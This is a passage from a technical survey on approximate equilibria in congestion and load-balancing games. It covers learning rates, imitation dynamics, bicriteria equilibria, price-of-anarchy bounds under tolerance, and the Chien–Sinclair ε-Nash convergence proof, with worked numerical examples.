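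These rates describe the gap between the potential and its minimum, not any user's gain. On identical machines with loads treated as a flow, a potential gap of h allows two loads to differ by at most 2√h. The example state reaches this bound, with a gap of 100 and a difference of 20 between its highest and lowest loads. The rate of 1/T² therefore guarantees that gains shrink like 1/T, while the rate of 1/√T guarantees only that they shrink like T^(−1/4).

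With finitely many players, Panageas and colleagues measure gains directly. Their players learn only the costs of the resources they used (semi-bandit feedback). If all players follow the algorithm, the sum of their possible gains, averaged over all rounds, falls below δ after a number of rounds of order m^6.5·n^7/δ^5. With m = 400 tasks and n = 4 machines, m^6.5·n^7 alone is about 10²¹, so the bound shows that the time grows at most polynomially, but not that it is short in practice. The bound implies that almost all rounds are near equilibrium, but not which ones. Panageas and colleagues knew of no convergence rate for the last round in congestion games, except when play starts close to an equilibrium.

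Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, proved such a rate from any starting point. In their model, all players have the same choices, and the cost of each resource strictly increases with the number of users. Players see the costs and loads of the resources they used, and they know the number of players. The target is the mixed equilibrium in which, for each resource, all players have the same probability of using it. The distance from this equilibrium is the largest absolute reduction in expected cost that any player could achieve by deviating.

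The proof by Michou and colleagues extends Rosenthal's potential to randomized choices. When all players use the same probabilities, this potential is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which is the symmetric equilibrium. It loses that shape when their probabilities differ, as they will when players learn independently. The proof therefore adds a penalty for deviating from the average player. The penalty is zero when all players agree, so it does not move the equilibrium, and if it is large enough, the whole function becomes bowl-shaped. Players can estimate the average behaviour from the loads of the resources they used, without communicating.

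The largest expected gain in round t is at most of order t^(−1/3), for every t. Halving this bound takes 8 times as many rounds, compared with 32 times for the bound on averaged gains of Panageas and colleagues. The improvement relies on a narrower class of games and on players seeing loads. The rate is the best possible for the amount of exploration the algorithm uses. In round t, players try random options with probability proportional to t^(−1/3), and if one of these options is clearly bad, that alone leaves them a possible gain of the same order.

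The algorithm works only if everyone uses it. Suppose there are two players and two links, each link's cost is its load, and one player always takes the first link. The other should take the second link, for a cost of 1. But the penalty pushes this player to imitate the opponent. With a penalty strength of 2, they choose the first link half the time, and their average cost is 1.5.

The players' probabilities converge here, but the assignment of tasks does not. In the symmetric equilibrium of the basic game with 400 tasks on four machines, every task chooses a machine uniformly at random. The highest and lowest loads then differ by about 20 on average, as they do in the example state. No task can lower its expected cost before the choices are made, but once the loads are visible, many tasks would benefit from moving. With a hundred times as many tasks, the typical difference is about 200 on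 loads of about 10,000. Such an assignment passes a percentage test with a tolerance of 5% but fails an absolute test with a tolerance of 5.

Guarantees for the last round can be slower than guarantees for the average. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) cites proofs that in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, players who see only their own payoffs can reach a rate of t^(−1/2) for the average but at best t^(−1/3) in expectation for the last round. If they also see the opponent's actions, the paper's algorithm achieves t^(−1/2) for the last round too. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) converts guarantees for the average into ones for the last round, but Michou and colleagues point out that its assumptions need not hold when congestion costs are nonlinear.

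### The reply from the percentage side

Chien and Sinclair defend their percentage measure as equally natural, and they also question how far results for other models carry over to congestion games. Some fast algorithms for additive equilibria assume that no single player has much influence on the others, and Chien and Sinclair believe this is false for congestion games in general. Their objection is weak for the basic load balancing game, where one task changes another's load by at most 1 out of a possible m.

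Their objection to infinitesimal users is stronger. They argue that such games, though apparently similar to games with finitely many players, are quite different because an exact equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time. The result of Blum and colleagues therefore shows that selfish learners approach an equilibrium that is easy to compute, and it does not address cases where finding one is hard.

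A percentage test also works better when costs grow very fast. Chien and Sinclair allow the cost of a resource to double with each additional user. Suppose 400 users share four such resources, with costs scaled so that a resource with all 400 users costs 1. A resource with 393 users then costs 2^(−7), or about 0.008. If 393 users are on one resource and 7 on another, each of the 393 could avoid almost their entire cost by moving to an empty resource. This state is still an approximate equilibrium under an additive tolerance of 0.01, because no user can save more than about 0.008. The percentage test rejects it for any ε up to 0.99.

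## Allowing a few tasks to stay dissatisfied

Under a percentage or an absolute tolerance, a state fails if one task can gain too much, even if 400,000 others cannot. In a large system, it may be enough for nearly all tasks to have a cost close to the average. This test needs two tolerances, one for how far a task's cost may be from the average and one for how many tasks may be further away. Researchers call the states that pass this test bicriteria equilibria.

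### Two tolerances

Fischer, Räcke and Vöcking used such a test for routing games with infinitely many negligibly small users. In a (δ, ε)-equilibrium, at most a fraction δ of the traffic is on routes whose cost differs from the average by more than a fraction ε of that average. From here on, δ denotes a share of the users rather than a tolerance in units of cost.

Ackermann, Berenbrink and colleagues, in *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, adapt the test to finitely many players. In load balancing, let L be the average cost of a task, and let L⁺ be the same average if each task's machine had one more task on it. A state is a (δ, ε, ν)-equilibrium if at most δ·m tasks are on machines whose cost is

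above (1 + ε)·L⁺ + ν or below (1 − ε)·L − ν.

The upper limit uses L⁺ because a task that joins another machine raises the load there. The number ν is a small allowance in units of cost, at least as large as any increase that one more task can cause on a nearly empty machine. In the basic game, ν is 1.

The average is over tasks, not machines, so crowded machines count for more. In the example state, with loads 110, 100, 100 and 90, L is 100.5 and L⁺ is 101.5. With ε = 0.05 and ν = 0, the band runs from about 95.5 to 106.6. The 110 tasks on the first machine and the 90 on the last fall outside it. They make up half of all tasks, so the state meets the definition only if δ is at least 0.5. Setting ν to 1 widens the band by one unit on each side, but the same tasks remain outside. With ε = 0.105, all 400 tasks are inside even with ν = 0.

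The 90 tasks on the last machine have no reason to move, but they count against the state because the other tasks could do better by copying their choice of machine.

### Copying a better-off task

Ackermann and colleagues justify the comparison with the average by how tasks gather information. In their imitation protocol, a task learns about other machines only by looking at other tasks, so what it typically finds is the average cost. In each round, all tasks do the following at the same time:

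1. The task picks another task uniformly at random and looks at that task's machine.
2. It works out its cost c′ on that machine if no other task moved, and compares this with its present cost c. If the saving c − c′ is at most ν, it stays.
3. Otherwise it moves with probability (λ/d)·(c − c′)/c.

Here λ is a small constant, and d is an upper bound on the elasticity of the cost functions. Elasticity is the percentage by which a cost grows when the load grows by 1%. Any cost proportional to the load, such as x or 1,000x, has elasticity 1, and a cost of x³ has elasticity 3.

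Suppose λ = 1 in the example state. A task on the first machine that picks a task on the last machine could save 17.3%, so it moves with probability 0.173. On average, about 13 tasks move in the first round, and the expected loads afterwards are 101.2, 100.2, 100.2 and 98.3.

Dividing by d prevents overshooting when costs rise steeply. Suppose one link has a constant cost of 1,000,000 and another has a cost equal to the cube of its number of users. If the second link has 95 users and the first has far more, a task on the first can save about 11.5% by switching. Without the division, about 11 tasks switch and raise the second link's cost to about 1.19 million, more than the first link costs. Dividing by d, which is 3 here, reduces the number to about 4, and the second link's cost stays below 1,000,000.

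### How long it takes

Ackermann and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds until the protocol first reaches a (δ, ε, ν)-equilibrium is at most of order

(d/(ε²δ)) · log(R₀/R*),

where R₀ is Rosenthal's potential at the start and R* is its smallest possible value. Halving δ doubles the bound and halving ε quadruples it.

The number of machines, n, can affect the bound only through the logarithm. In the basic game, R₀/R* is at most n, and for 400 tasks on four machines it is at most 80,200/20,200, or about 4. The bound is therefore of order (log n)/(ε²δ), whatever the number of tasks. In a network, the number of possible routes can be very large, but it does not appear in the bound. This is because a task that picks another task at random finds a fast route with a probability equal to the share of tasks already on fast routes, however many other routes exist.

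Steep cost functions also slow convergence less than earlier bounds implied. In the model with infinitely many users, those bounds grew in proportion to the steepest slope of any cost function. The bounds in *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (Fischer, 2007) grow only with the logarithm of that slope, and Fischer shows that elasticity is what limits the speed.

The constant hidden in the bound is large. One step of the proof by Ackermann and colleagues requires λ to be below 1/(2e⁸ + 8), or about 1/6,000. With λ that small, the example state would have only one move in roughly 460 rounds. The restriction comes from the proof technique, and larger values may well work, but the theorem does not cover them.

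### Why the potential falls quickly

The proof shows that Rosenthal's potential R falls on average by at least a fixed fraction in every round as long as the state fails the test.

Suppose more than δ·m tasks are outside the band. Then at least half of them are above it or at least half are below it. In the first case, at least δ·m/2 tasks are above the band. If one of them copies a random task, its new cost is on average at most L⁺, so it saves on average at least a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of its present cost. The ν in the definition ensures that the savings used in this calculation are large enough to trigger a move.

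A task's chance of moving is proportional to its saving, and a lone move lowers R by exactly that saving. The expected fall is therefore proportional to the square of the saving, which gives the ε² in the bound. There are at least δ·m/2 such tasks, each with a cost above L⁺, so the total expected fall is of order (ε²δ/d)·m·L⁺. Each task contributes no more than its present cost to R, so R is at most m·L⁺. The expected fall is therefore at least a fraction of order ε²δ/d of R.

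If many tasks are below the band instead, the other tasks pick them often enough to give a fall of the same order.

This adds up the savings as if each task moved alone. When several tasks join the same machine, each saves less than it expected. However, a machine's expected number of arrivals is proportional to the number of tasks already there, because tasks move by copying others. For tasks with a relative saving of s, the load grows by at most the fraction λs/d on average, so the cost grows by at most a fraction of roughly λs, which is a small part of the saving when λ is small. Ackermann and colleagues also account for random variation around these averages and show that simultaneous moves cancel at most half of the expected fall.

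A quantity that shrinks by a fixed fraction per round falls from R₀ to R* in a number of rounds proportional to log(R₀/R*), which gives the bound.

### Counting every bad round

A process can leave a (δ, ε, ν)-equilibrium after reaching it, even while the loads are becoming more balanced. Suppose the loads are 133, 133, 133 and 1. The average cost is about 132.7, and 399 tasks have costs very close to it, so the state satisfies the definition with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. As tasks copy the one on the last machine, the loads pass through states such as 120, 120, 120 and 40. The average cost is then 112, and all 400 tasks are outside the band, although R has fallen from 26,734 to 22,600.

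The hitting time is 0 here because the process starts in a state that passes the test, so it is uninformative. Ackermann and colleagues point out that their proof also bounds the expected total number of rounds, over the whole process, in which the state fails the test. Each such round lowers R by a fixed fraction on average, and the other rounds do not raise it on average. Since R cannot fall below R*, the expected number of failing rounds is limited.

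The total number of bad rounds does not grow with the length of the process. The guarantee of Blum and colleagues for no-regret users instead allows a small fraction of all days to be bad. Neither result determines when the bad rounds occur.

The total excludes good rounds, however many there are. Suppose four machines have loads of 133, 133, 133 and 1. In each round, about one task picks the lone task on the last machine and then moves there with a probability just under λ. The first move therefore takes about 1/λ rounds, or 6,000 if λ is 1/6,000, and all of these rounds are good.

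### Why δ cannot be zero

Ackermann and colleagues show that the last few tasks can take much longer than the rest. Suppose there are twice as many tasks as machines, with three tasks on one machine, one on another and two on each of the rest. The only improving move is from the machine with three tasks to the machine with one. In any protocol where tasks pick a random task or machine and then decide whether to move, the chance that a task on the first machine picks the second, or the single task there, is at most of order 1/n in each round. The expected wait is therefore at least of order n. With ν = 0 and ε below 0.5, only the single task with load 1 is outside the band, so ignoring one of the 2n tasks is enough for the state to count as an approximate equilibrium immediately.

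Continuing until no task can save more than ν by copying another takes longer still. For the basic game, Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound of order m⁴ rounds. They also describe networks with linear costs in which, if players move one at a time and accept any improvement, every sequence of imitations that ends in a stable state is exponentially long. To build these networks, they start from games in which each player has two options and best moves take exponentially long. For each original player they add two more, one on each option, so that both options remain available to copy.

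### States that pass but are far from equilibrium

In their paper on load balancing in networks, Berenbrink and colleagues object that the states imitation reaches may be far from any exact or approximate Nash equilibrium. If all 400 tasks are on one machine, every task has exactly the average cost, so the state satisfies the definition with δ = 0 and ε = 0. Each task could cut its load from 400 to 1 by moving to an idle machine, but none will, because the other machines have no tasks to copy.

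The table gives the share of tasks outside the band for ε = 0.05 and ν = 0. It also gives the largest percentage by which any task could cut its load by moving alone, which is the smallest ε for which the state is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

| Loads | Tasks outside the band | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|
| 110, 100, 100, 90 | 50% | 17.3% |
| 120, 120, 120, 40 | 100% | 65.8% |
| 133, 133, 133, 1 | 0.25% | 98.5% |
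| 134, 133, 133, 0 | 0% | 99.3% |
| 400, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 99.75% |

The ranking of the states by tasks outside the band is almost the reverse of their ranking by possible savings. Imitation will eventually balance the loads in the third state but can never move the system out of the last two.

The third state also shows that it is misleading to describe these equilibria as states in which almost all tasks are almost satisfied. Only one task is outside the band, but each of the other 399 could reduce its latency by more than 98%. They count as satisfied only because they are compared with the tasks they are likely to meet. Fotakis, Kaporis and Spirakis use a related test that limits the number of machines whose latency is far too high or far too low. In the third state, a quarter of the machines are in one of these two groups.

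In the basic game, the objection applies in only one direction. Every ε-Nash equilibrium passes the average-based test with δ = 0, ν = 1 and a slightly larger tolerance, ε/(1 − ε). The converse nearly holds if δ = 0 and no machine is empty, because all loads are then within the band and, when they are large, no task can save more than about 2ε. It can fail when some machines are idle or have so few tasks that the δ allowance covers them.

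### Starting at random and adding exploration

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that imitation can get stuck when all tasks use the same high-cost option. One of several remedies they offer is to start each task on a random machine. If empty machines have zero cost and the set of machines is fixed, the probability that any machine becomes empty within a polynomial number of rounds is exponentially small in the number of tasks. With 400 tasks on four machines, the chance that some machine starts empty is about 4 in 10⁵⁰. With enough tasks, the protocol can also drop the threshold ν, and it then very probably converges to an exact Nash equilibrium. But this requires many tasks per machine. With as many machines as tasks, a random start leaves about 37% of the machines empty.

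Another remedy is to place a dummy task on every option, so that real tasks can always find that option. Four machines would need only four dummies. For routes in a network, the bound on convergence time stays the same only if there are at least about as many real tasks as routes, which is often impossible.

The most general remedy is exploration, in which a task picks a machine or route uniformly at random instead of picking another task to imitate. Exploration needs much stronger damping, because many tasks can now move to an empty machine at once. In the basic game, the moving probability is λ·(n/m)·(c − c′)/c, so each machine has at most about λ arrivals per round on average. If all 400 tasks start on one machine and λ = 1, about three of them leave in the first round. If tasks choose between exploring and imitating with equal probability in each round, exploration finds the idle machines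 and imitation then brings more tasks to them.

The mixed protocol eventually reaches an exact Nash equilibrium, and its bound for reaching a (δ, ε, ν)-equilibrium is at most twice that for pure imitation. But this second bound still uses the average-based test, which the state with all 400 tasks on one machine passes at the start. For exact equilibria, Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound only for pure exploration, and in the basic game it is again of order m⁴. So exploration removes the permanent traps, but the results do not show that the mixed protocol reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium quickly.

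Ackermann and colleagues also caution that information about new options may be hard to obtain, and that exploration alone converges much more slowly. These are good reasons to imitate in a network with a vast number of routes. They matter less in the basic game with four machines, where a task can look at a random machine.

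## Judging a state by its total cost or its largest load

The definitions so far depend on what individual tasks can gain, but whoever runs the machines may care more about the system as a whole. They might look at the total cost of all tasks (m times the average delay), the largest load (which determines when the last machine finishes), or the gap between the largest and smallest loads.

For equal tasks on identical machines, the best move saves the gap between the largest and smallest loads minus 1, so a gap of 20 is equivalent to an absolute tolerance of 19. Total cost and largest load, however, can be close to optimal even when nearly every task could lower its cost by moving.

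| Loads | Total cost above the minimum | Largest load above the average | Gap | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 100, 100, 90 | 0.5% | 10% | 20 | 17.3% |
| 101 on each of 99 machines, 1 on the last | 1.0% | 1% | 100 | 98.0% |
| 400, 0, 0, 0 | 300% | 300% | 400 | 99.75% |

In the middle row, any of the 10,000 tasks except one could cut its load from 101 to 2 by moving alone to the almost idle machine. But leaving one of 100 machines almost idle wastes only about 1% of the capacity, so an operator has little reason to care.

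### How large the largest load can be

In the other direction, an approximate equilibrium does limit the largest load. Let M be the largest load in an ε-Nash equilibrium. The smallest load is at most the average, m/n, so a task on the fullest machine could have a load of at most m/n + 1 by moving to the emptiest. The definition requires this new load to be at least (1 − ε)M, and therefore

M ≤ (m/n + 1)/(1 − ε).

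For the example state, with ε = 0.173, the bound is 101/(1 − 0.173), or about 122, and the actual largest load is 110.

The bound is loose here because it allows the emptiest machine to have the average load even though another machine is above average. The other n − 1 machines have an average load of (m − M)/(n − 1), and using this instead of m/n gives

M ≤ (m + n − 1)/(n − (n − 1)ε).

In the example, the sharper bound is 115.7, and the largest load can reach 115, with loads of 115, 95, 95 and 95. With 100 machines and the same average load, the sharper bound is 121.8, so the simple bound is nearly as tight when there are many machines.

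No assignment has a largest load below the average, m/n. So if the tolerance is 10% and the average load is 100, selfish tasks end up with a largest load at most 12% above the best possible.

When tasks have different weights, the largest load can be further above the lowest possible one, even at an exact equilibrium. Suppose two machines have tasks of weights 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the two heavy tasks share a machine, the loads are 4 and 2, and neither heavy task gains by moving because its load would still be 4. The best assignment has loads of 3 and 3. For n identical machines, *Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines* (2017) gives 2n/(n + 1) as the worst ratio between the largest load at an exact equilibrium and the lowest possible largest load. This ratio is 4/3 for two machines and 1.6 for four.

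The argument for equal tasks extends to this case. If the fullest machine has only one task, no assignment has a smaller largest load. Otherwise, its lightest task weighs at most M/2, so that task could move to a machine where its load would be at most (W − M)/(n − 1) + M/2, where W is the total weight. Requiring this to be at least (1 − ε)M gives a ratio of at most

2n/(n + 1 − 2(n − 1)ε)

for ε up to 1/2. With four machines, a tolerance of 10% raises the limit from 1.6 to 1.82.

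If each task can have a different running time on each machine, there is no limit to how many times larger an equilibrium's largest load can be than the optimum. Suppose task A takes 1 minute on the first machine and 100 on the second, and task B the reverse. If both are on their slow machines, each has a load of 100. If either task moved alone to its fast machine, its load would be 101, because the other task is still there. This is therefore an exact equilibrium, and its largest load is 100 times the optimum.

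### Total cost on identical machines

For m equal tasks on n identical machines, the total cost is the sum of the squared loads. This equals m²/n + Φ, where Φ is the sum of the squared deviations from the average load, so small imbalances barely affect the total cost.

Suppose all loads lie between L and κL. Then (x − L)(x − κL) ≤ 0 for every load x, so x² ≤ (κ + 1)Lx − κL². Adding this up over all machines and choosing the worst L shows that the total cost is at most

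(κ + 1)²/(4κ)

times m²/n. The excess over 1 is (κ − 1)²/(4κ), so it grows with the square of the imbalance. In an ε-Nash equilibrium with large loads, κ is about 1/(1 − ε). A tolerance of 10% can therefore raise the total cost by at most about 0.3%, although it can raise the largest load by about 11%.

Total cost is thus an easy standard to meet in the basic game. It is harder to meet when machines differ, when tasks can use only some machines, or when routes consist of several links.

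### The price of anarchy with a tolerance

Christodoulou and colleagues studied how the price of anarchy changes when players tolerate small losses. They use the (1 + η) form, in which η = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.091.

The proof is short for infinitesimal users and linear costs. Let x be the load on a resource at the approximate equilibrium, y its load in the state with the lowest total cost, and c its cost function. Let C and C* be the total costs of the two states.

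1. Each user's cost is at most 1 + η times what it would be on the route that user takes in the optimal state. Adding this up over all users gives C ≤ (1 + η)·Σ c(x)·y.
2. Since xy ≤ x²/4 + y², a linear cost function satisfies c(x)·y ≤ c(x)·x/4 + c(y)·y. The sum in step 1 is therefore at most C/4 + C*.
3. Solving C ≤ (1 + η)(C/4 + C*) for C/C* gives a price of anarchy of at most 4(1 + η)/(3 − η).

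This bound is tight for η up to 1. If every player has size 1, a player who switches adds 1 to the load, so y(x + 1) replaces xy. For whole numbers x and y, y(x + 1) is at most x²/3 + 5y²/3, and the same steps give a bound of 5(1 + η)/(2 − η), which is tight for η up to 1/3.

| Tolerance η | Worst equilibrium, infinitesimal users | Worst equilibrium, unit-size players | Best equilibrium, infinitesimal users |
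|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 2.89 | 1.25 |
| 1/3 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 7.33 | 1.00 |

Steeper costs make the ratio larger. If costs are polynomials of degree 3, a general formula from Christodoulou and colleagues gives a ratio of 1.90 for exact equilibria of infinitesimal users and 2.29 for approximate equilibria with η = 0.1.

The values in the last column of the table fall because a larger tolerance admits more states, including better ones. At η = 1, the state with the lowest total cost is an approximate equilibrium. A standard example is Pigou's network, which carries one unit of traffic over two parallel links. The first link's cost equals its traffic, and the second has a constant cost of 1. At the exact equilibrium, all traffic takes the first link, for a total cost of 1. Splitting the traffic evenly gives the lowest total cost, 0.75, but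 this state is far from an exact equilibrium because users of the second link could halve their cost by switching.

### Load balancing in particular

In load balancing, each task chooses a single machine. Whether this rules out the worst cases depends on the tasks and machines. *The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games* (Bilò and Vinci, 2022) collects the following values for exact equilibria with costs linear in the load, except for the first, which holds because every equilibrium in the basic game is perfectly balanced. With weighted tasks, each task's cost counts in proportion to its weight.

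| Tasks | Machines | Machines a task may use | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Identical | Any | 1 |
| Different weights | Identical | Any | 1.125 |
| Equal | Different | Any | 1.333 |
| Equal | Identical | Only some | 2.012 |
| Equal | Different | Only some | 2.5 |
| Different weights | Different | Any | 2.618 |

The last two values are as high as in congestion games generally. Bilò and Vinci prove that this also holds with a tolerance, for linear costs and many others. With η = 0.1, 2.5 rises to 2.89 and 2.618 to 3.01.

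Their construction for equal tasks arranges the machines in levels, and each task can use only two machines, one in the level directly below the other. In the upper half of the levels, every machine has two tasks, and each of them can move to a different machine in the level below. In the lower half, every machine has one task. Machines get faster with each level down, but only to the point where no task can gain more than the tolerance by moving down alone.

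If all tasks moved down together, nearly every machine would have exactly one task. The total cost in the upper half would fall to a quarter, because each machine there would have half as many tasks and each task would have half the cost. The total cost in the lower half would hardly change. For η = 0 and many levels, the two halves contribute equally to the total cost after the move, so the ratio of the total cost before the move to the total cost after it is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

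The bound is much lower when the machines are identical and open to all tasks. For costs equal to loads, Bilò and Vinci's bound is (3 + η)²/(8(1 − η²)), which is 1.125 for exact equilibria and 1.21 for η = 0.1. Three machines with two tasks of weight 3 and six of weight 1 can reach 1.125. If the heavy tasks share one machine and the light ones fill the other two, the loads are 6, 3 and 3. A heavy task gains nothing by moving, because its load would still be 6. The total cost is 36 + 9 + 9 = 54, while loads of 4, 4 and 4 would cost 48.

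### How much the tolerance itself changes

The price of anarchy compares an approximate equilibrium with the optimum. Exact equilibria may already be far from the optimum, so the ratio combines that gap with the effect of the approximation. For linear costs, the bound falls to 4/3, not 1, as η shrinks to 0. Cheng and Jiang separate the two effects by comparing approximate equilibria with exact ones. They study infinitesimal users, for whom all exact equilibria have the same total cost.

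If costs are polynomials of degree at most d and the tolerance η is small, the total cost of an approximate equilibrium can be lower or higher than that of an exact one by a fraction of up to about √(dη). For linear costs and a tolerance of 1%, it can be up to 8.6% lower or 11% higher.

Ten copies of Pigou's network in a row show how a small tolerance can have such a large effect. One unit of traffic must pass through all ten copies, and costs are travel times. At the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the traffic-dependent link in every copy, and the trip takes 10 units of time.

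If the drivers split into ten equal groups and each group takes the constant link in a different copy, every traffic-dependent link carries 0.9 units and takes 0.9. Each driver's trip then takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1, while the fastest route, which avoids all constant links, takes 9. The drivers' routes are about 1% slower than the fastest, but their travel time is 9% lower than at the exact equilibrium. Each driver loses 0.1 in one copy by not taking the faster link, but saves 0.1 in each of the other nine, compared with the exact equilibrium, because other drivers take the constant link there. No approximate equilibrium with this tolerance can do better when travel times are linear in traffic.

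This multiplication does not occur with a single copy. With the same tolerance, at most 1/91 of the traffic can take the constant link, and the total cost falls by only 1.1%.

Load balancing corresponds to a single copy, because the machines are parallel links. There, the total cost can fall by about η and rise by at most η, whatever the degree of the polynomial. This follows from comparing the traffic on each link with its traffic at the exact equilibrium, where every used link has the same cost L and no unused link is cheaper:

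- Some link that carries traffic at the exact equilibrium has no more traffic now, so it costs at most L. Every used link then costs at most (1 + η)L, which limits the rise.
- Some link that carries traffic now has at least as much as at the exact equilibrium, so it costs at least L. No link can then cost less than L/(1 + η), which limits the fall.

The total cost can rise by a fraction η if two links have constant costs of 1 and 1 + η and everyone takes the slower one. On identical links, the earlier calculation gives a rise of only about η²/4.

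In general networks, Cheng and Jiang find changes of order √η in both directions even when no route has more than three links. If costs may be any continuous nondecreasing functions, then for any fixed tolerance, however small, an approximate equilibrium can have an arbitrarily small fraction of the total cost of an exact one.

For parallel links, a high total cost is weak evidence that users are far from equilibrium. The exact equilibrium of Pigou's network has a total cost a third above the optimum, while a tolerance of 1% changes the cost by about 1%.

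### Reaching a low total cost without reaching an equilibrium

Total cost is also useful in games where players may need exponentially many moves to reach even an approximate equilibrium. Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues show in *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games* that in many such games, the total cost falls nearly to the price of anarchy bound after polynomially many moves.

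Players move one at a time and make only ε-moves. An adversary may choose the order, but every player must get a turn at least once in every T steps. Each resource must also satisfy a bounded jump condition, which means that one more user raises its cost by at most a constant factor. If costs are linear, the total cost falls to 2.5·(1 + O(θ)) times the optimum within a number of steps of order

(m/(εθ))·log(R₀/R*)·T,

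where R₀ and R* are the initial and lowest values of Rosenthal's potential. The number θ sets the accuracy. It must be below 1/8 and at least 4ε, so the theorem covers tolerances below about 3%.

The proof adds up how much each player could save by moving alone. In games with linear costs, the total cost is at most twice this sum plus 2.5 times the optimum. So if the sum is a small fraction of the total cost, the total cost is at most slightly more than 2.5 times the optimum.

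Otherwise, the players who can make ε-moves could together save more than a fraction θ of the total cost, up to constants, so one of them could save at least a fraction θ/m of the total cost. Since R never exceeds the total cost, that player's move would lower R by at least a fraction θ/m.

The player may have to wait for a turn, and other players' moves may remove the saving in the meantime. But a move can change another player's cost only by about as much as the mover's own cost, so only movers with high costs can remove a large saving. Each of these movers has cut their own cost by more than the fraction ε, which also lowers R. So whether the player moves or loses the saving, R falls by at least a fraction of order εθ/m every T steps.

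The argument does not lead to an approximate equilibrium because it leaves out players whose costs are a tiny part of the total. Such players may still be able to halve their costs, and their moves barely lower R, so they can make a great many moves.

The total cost can also rise again later. Awerbuch and colleagues give the same bound for the number of states in which it is too high as for the time to reach a good state. With linear costs, the total cost is at most twice R, and R keeps falling, so after the first good state the total cost never exceeds about five times the optimum.

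This result depends on players ignoring small gains. Awerbuch and colleagues construct a game with linear costs in which players always make their best move and all get regular turns. Even after exponentially many steps, the total cost can be of order √m/log m times the optimum. Some players act as the digits of a binary counter, and each has a low-cost alternative. Whenever one of these players gets a turn, about √m other players are occupying its alternative, so it stays put.

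A stricter order of moves can replace the tolerance. According to earlier work cited in *On the Impact of Fair Best Response Dynamics* (2011), if each of the m players moves exactly once in every m moves, best responses take on the order of m·log log m moves to reach a state whose total cost is comparable to an equilibrium's. No rule based on selfish moves can guarantee a ratio below the price of anarchy from every starting point, since players who start at the worst equilibrium never leave it.

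This makes total cost a realistic target for a large network in which players may never settle. An operator can promise a reasonable average delay long before anyone can promise that players will stop moving. But a bound of 2.5 times the minimum total cost limits only the average, so individual players may still have much to gain. In the basic game with 400 tasks on four machines, loads of 312, 30, 29 and 29 have a total cost just under 2.5 times the minimum, yet each of the 312 tasks on the first machine could cut its load by 90% by moving.

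## How many moves it takes when tasks move one at a time

Chien and Sinclair proved that in a large class of congestion games, players who move one at a time can quickly reach an ε-Nash equilibrium, not just a low total cost. This class includes games where the path to an exact equilibrium can be exponentially long.

### The ε-Nash dynamics

Chien and Sinclair analyse the ε-Nash dynamics. At each step, one player makes an ε-move, which cuts that player's cost by more than the fraction ε. If several players have ε-moves, the one with the largest relative saving moves, and ties are broken arbitrarily. The process stops at an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player has an ε-move.

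In the example state, the loads are 110, 100, 100 and 90. With ε = 0.1, only the tasks on the first machine have ε-moves, and only to the last machine. After five of them move, the loads are 105, 100, 100 and 95. The best remaining move saves only 8.6%, so the process stops. With ε = 0, it would continue for five more moves, until all loads are 100.

Every ε-move lowers Rosenthal's potential R by the mover's saving, so a limit on the number of moves requires a lower limit on that saving. Giannakopoulos (2023), in *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*, gives a simple one that holds for every congestion game and every order of moves. Let c_min and c_max be the lowest and highest costs that any of the n resources can have. Each ε-move lowers R by more than ε·c_min, and R is never above m·n·c_max, so there are fewer than

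(1/ε)·m·n·c_max/c_min

moves. The bound is useless when costs grow quickly. Suppose 100 players share four resources and the cost of each resource doubles with every additional user. The highest cost is then 2⁹⁹ times the lowest, and with ε = 0.1 the bound is about 2.5 × 10³³ moves. Chien and Sinclair's theorem has only the logarithm of the costs in place of their ratio, and for this game it gives about 146,000.

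### Symmetry and bounded jumps

The theorem needs two conditions. The game must be symmetric, so that all players have the same choices, and each resource must satisfy the α-bounded jump condition. If c(t) is the cost of a resource with t users, this condition is

c(t + 1) ≤ α·c(t) for every t ≥ 1.

If the cost equals the load, the largest relative jump is from one user to two, so α = 2. If the cost is the cube of the load, α = 8. A cost that doubles with each added user also has α = 2, so the condition allows exponential growth. The condition rules out a resource whose cost is close to zero for one user and very large for two.

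Together, the two conditions mean that any player can copy another player's move without incurring much more delay. Symmetry alone does not ensure this. Any congestion game can be made formally symmetric by adding to each player's choices a private resource whose delay is low for one user and extremely high for two. All players may then use all choices, but only one player can use each original player's set of choices without extreme delay, so the game is the original with the players relabelled. A theorem without the jump condition would therefore cover every congestion game, and it would be false. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* cites games with bounded jumps but different choices for different players, in which every sequence of approximate improving moves from some starting state is exponentially long.

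### The theorem and its proof

In a symmetric game with m players and α-bounded jumps, the ε-Nash dynamics reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium from any starting state after at most

(mα/ε)·ln(mC)

moves, rounded up, where C is an upper bound on any player's cost. Costs are positive whole numbers.

Suppose player i is about to make a move that changes its cost from cᵢ to cᵢ′. Let j be any other player, with cost cⱼ.

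1. If j switched to i's new choice instead, j's cost would be at most α·cᵢ′. On a resource that i is not yet using, i would be an additional user, and j would pay no more than i. On a resource that i already uses and keeps, i adds nobody, but j might add one user, which raises the cost by at most a factor of α.
2. Player i went first, so j's relative saving from this switch is at most i's. The ratio of j's new cost to cⱼ is therefore at least cᵢ′/cᵢ. Since j's new cost is at most α·cᵢ′, it follows that cⱼ ≤ α·cᵢ. The mover's cost is thus at least 1/α of the largest cost.
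3. R is at most the sum of all players' costs, which is at most m times the largest cost, and so at most mα·cᵢ. The mover's cost is therefore at least R/(αm).
4. The move saves more than ε·cᵢ, so it lowers R by more than the fraction ε/(αm).
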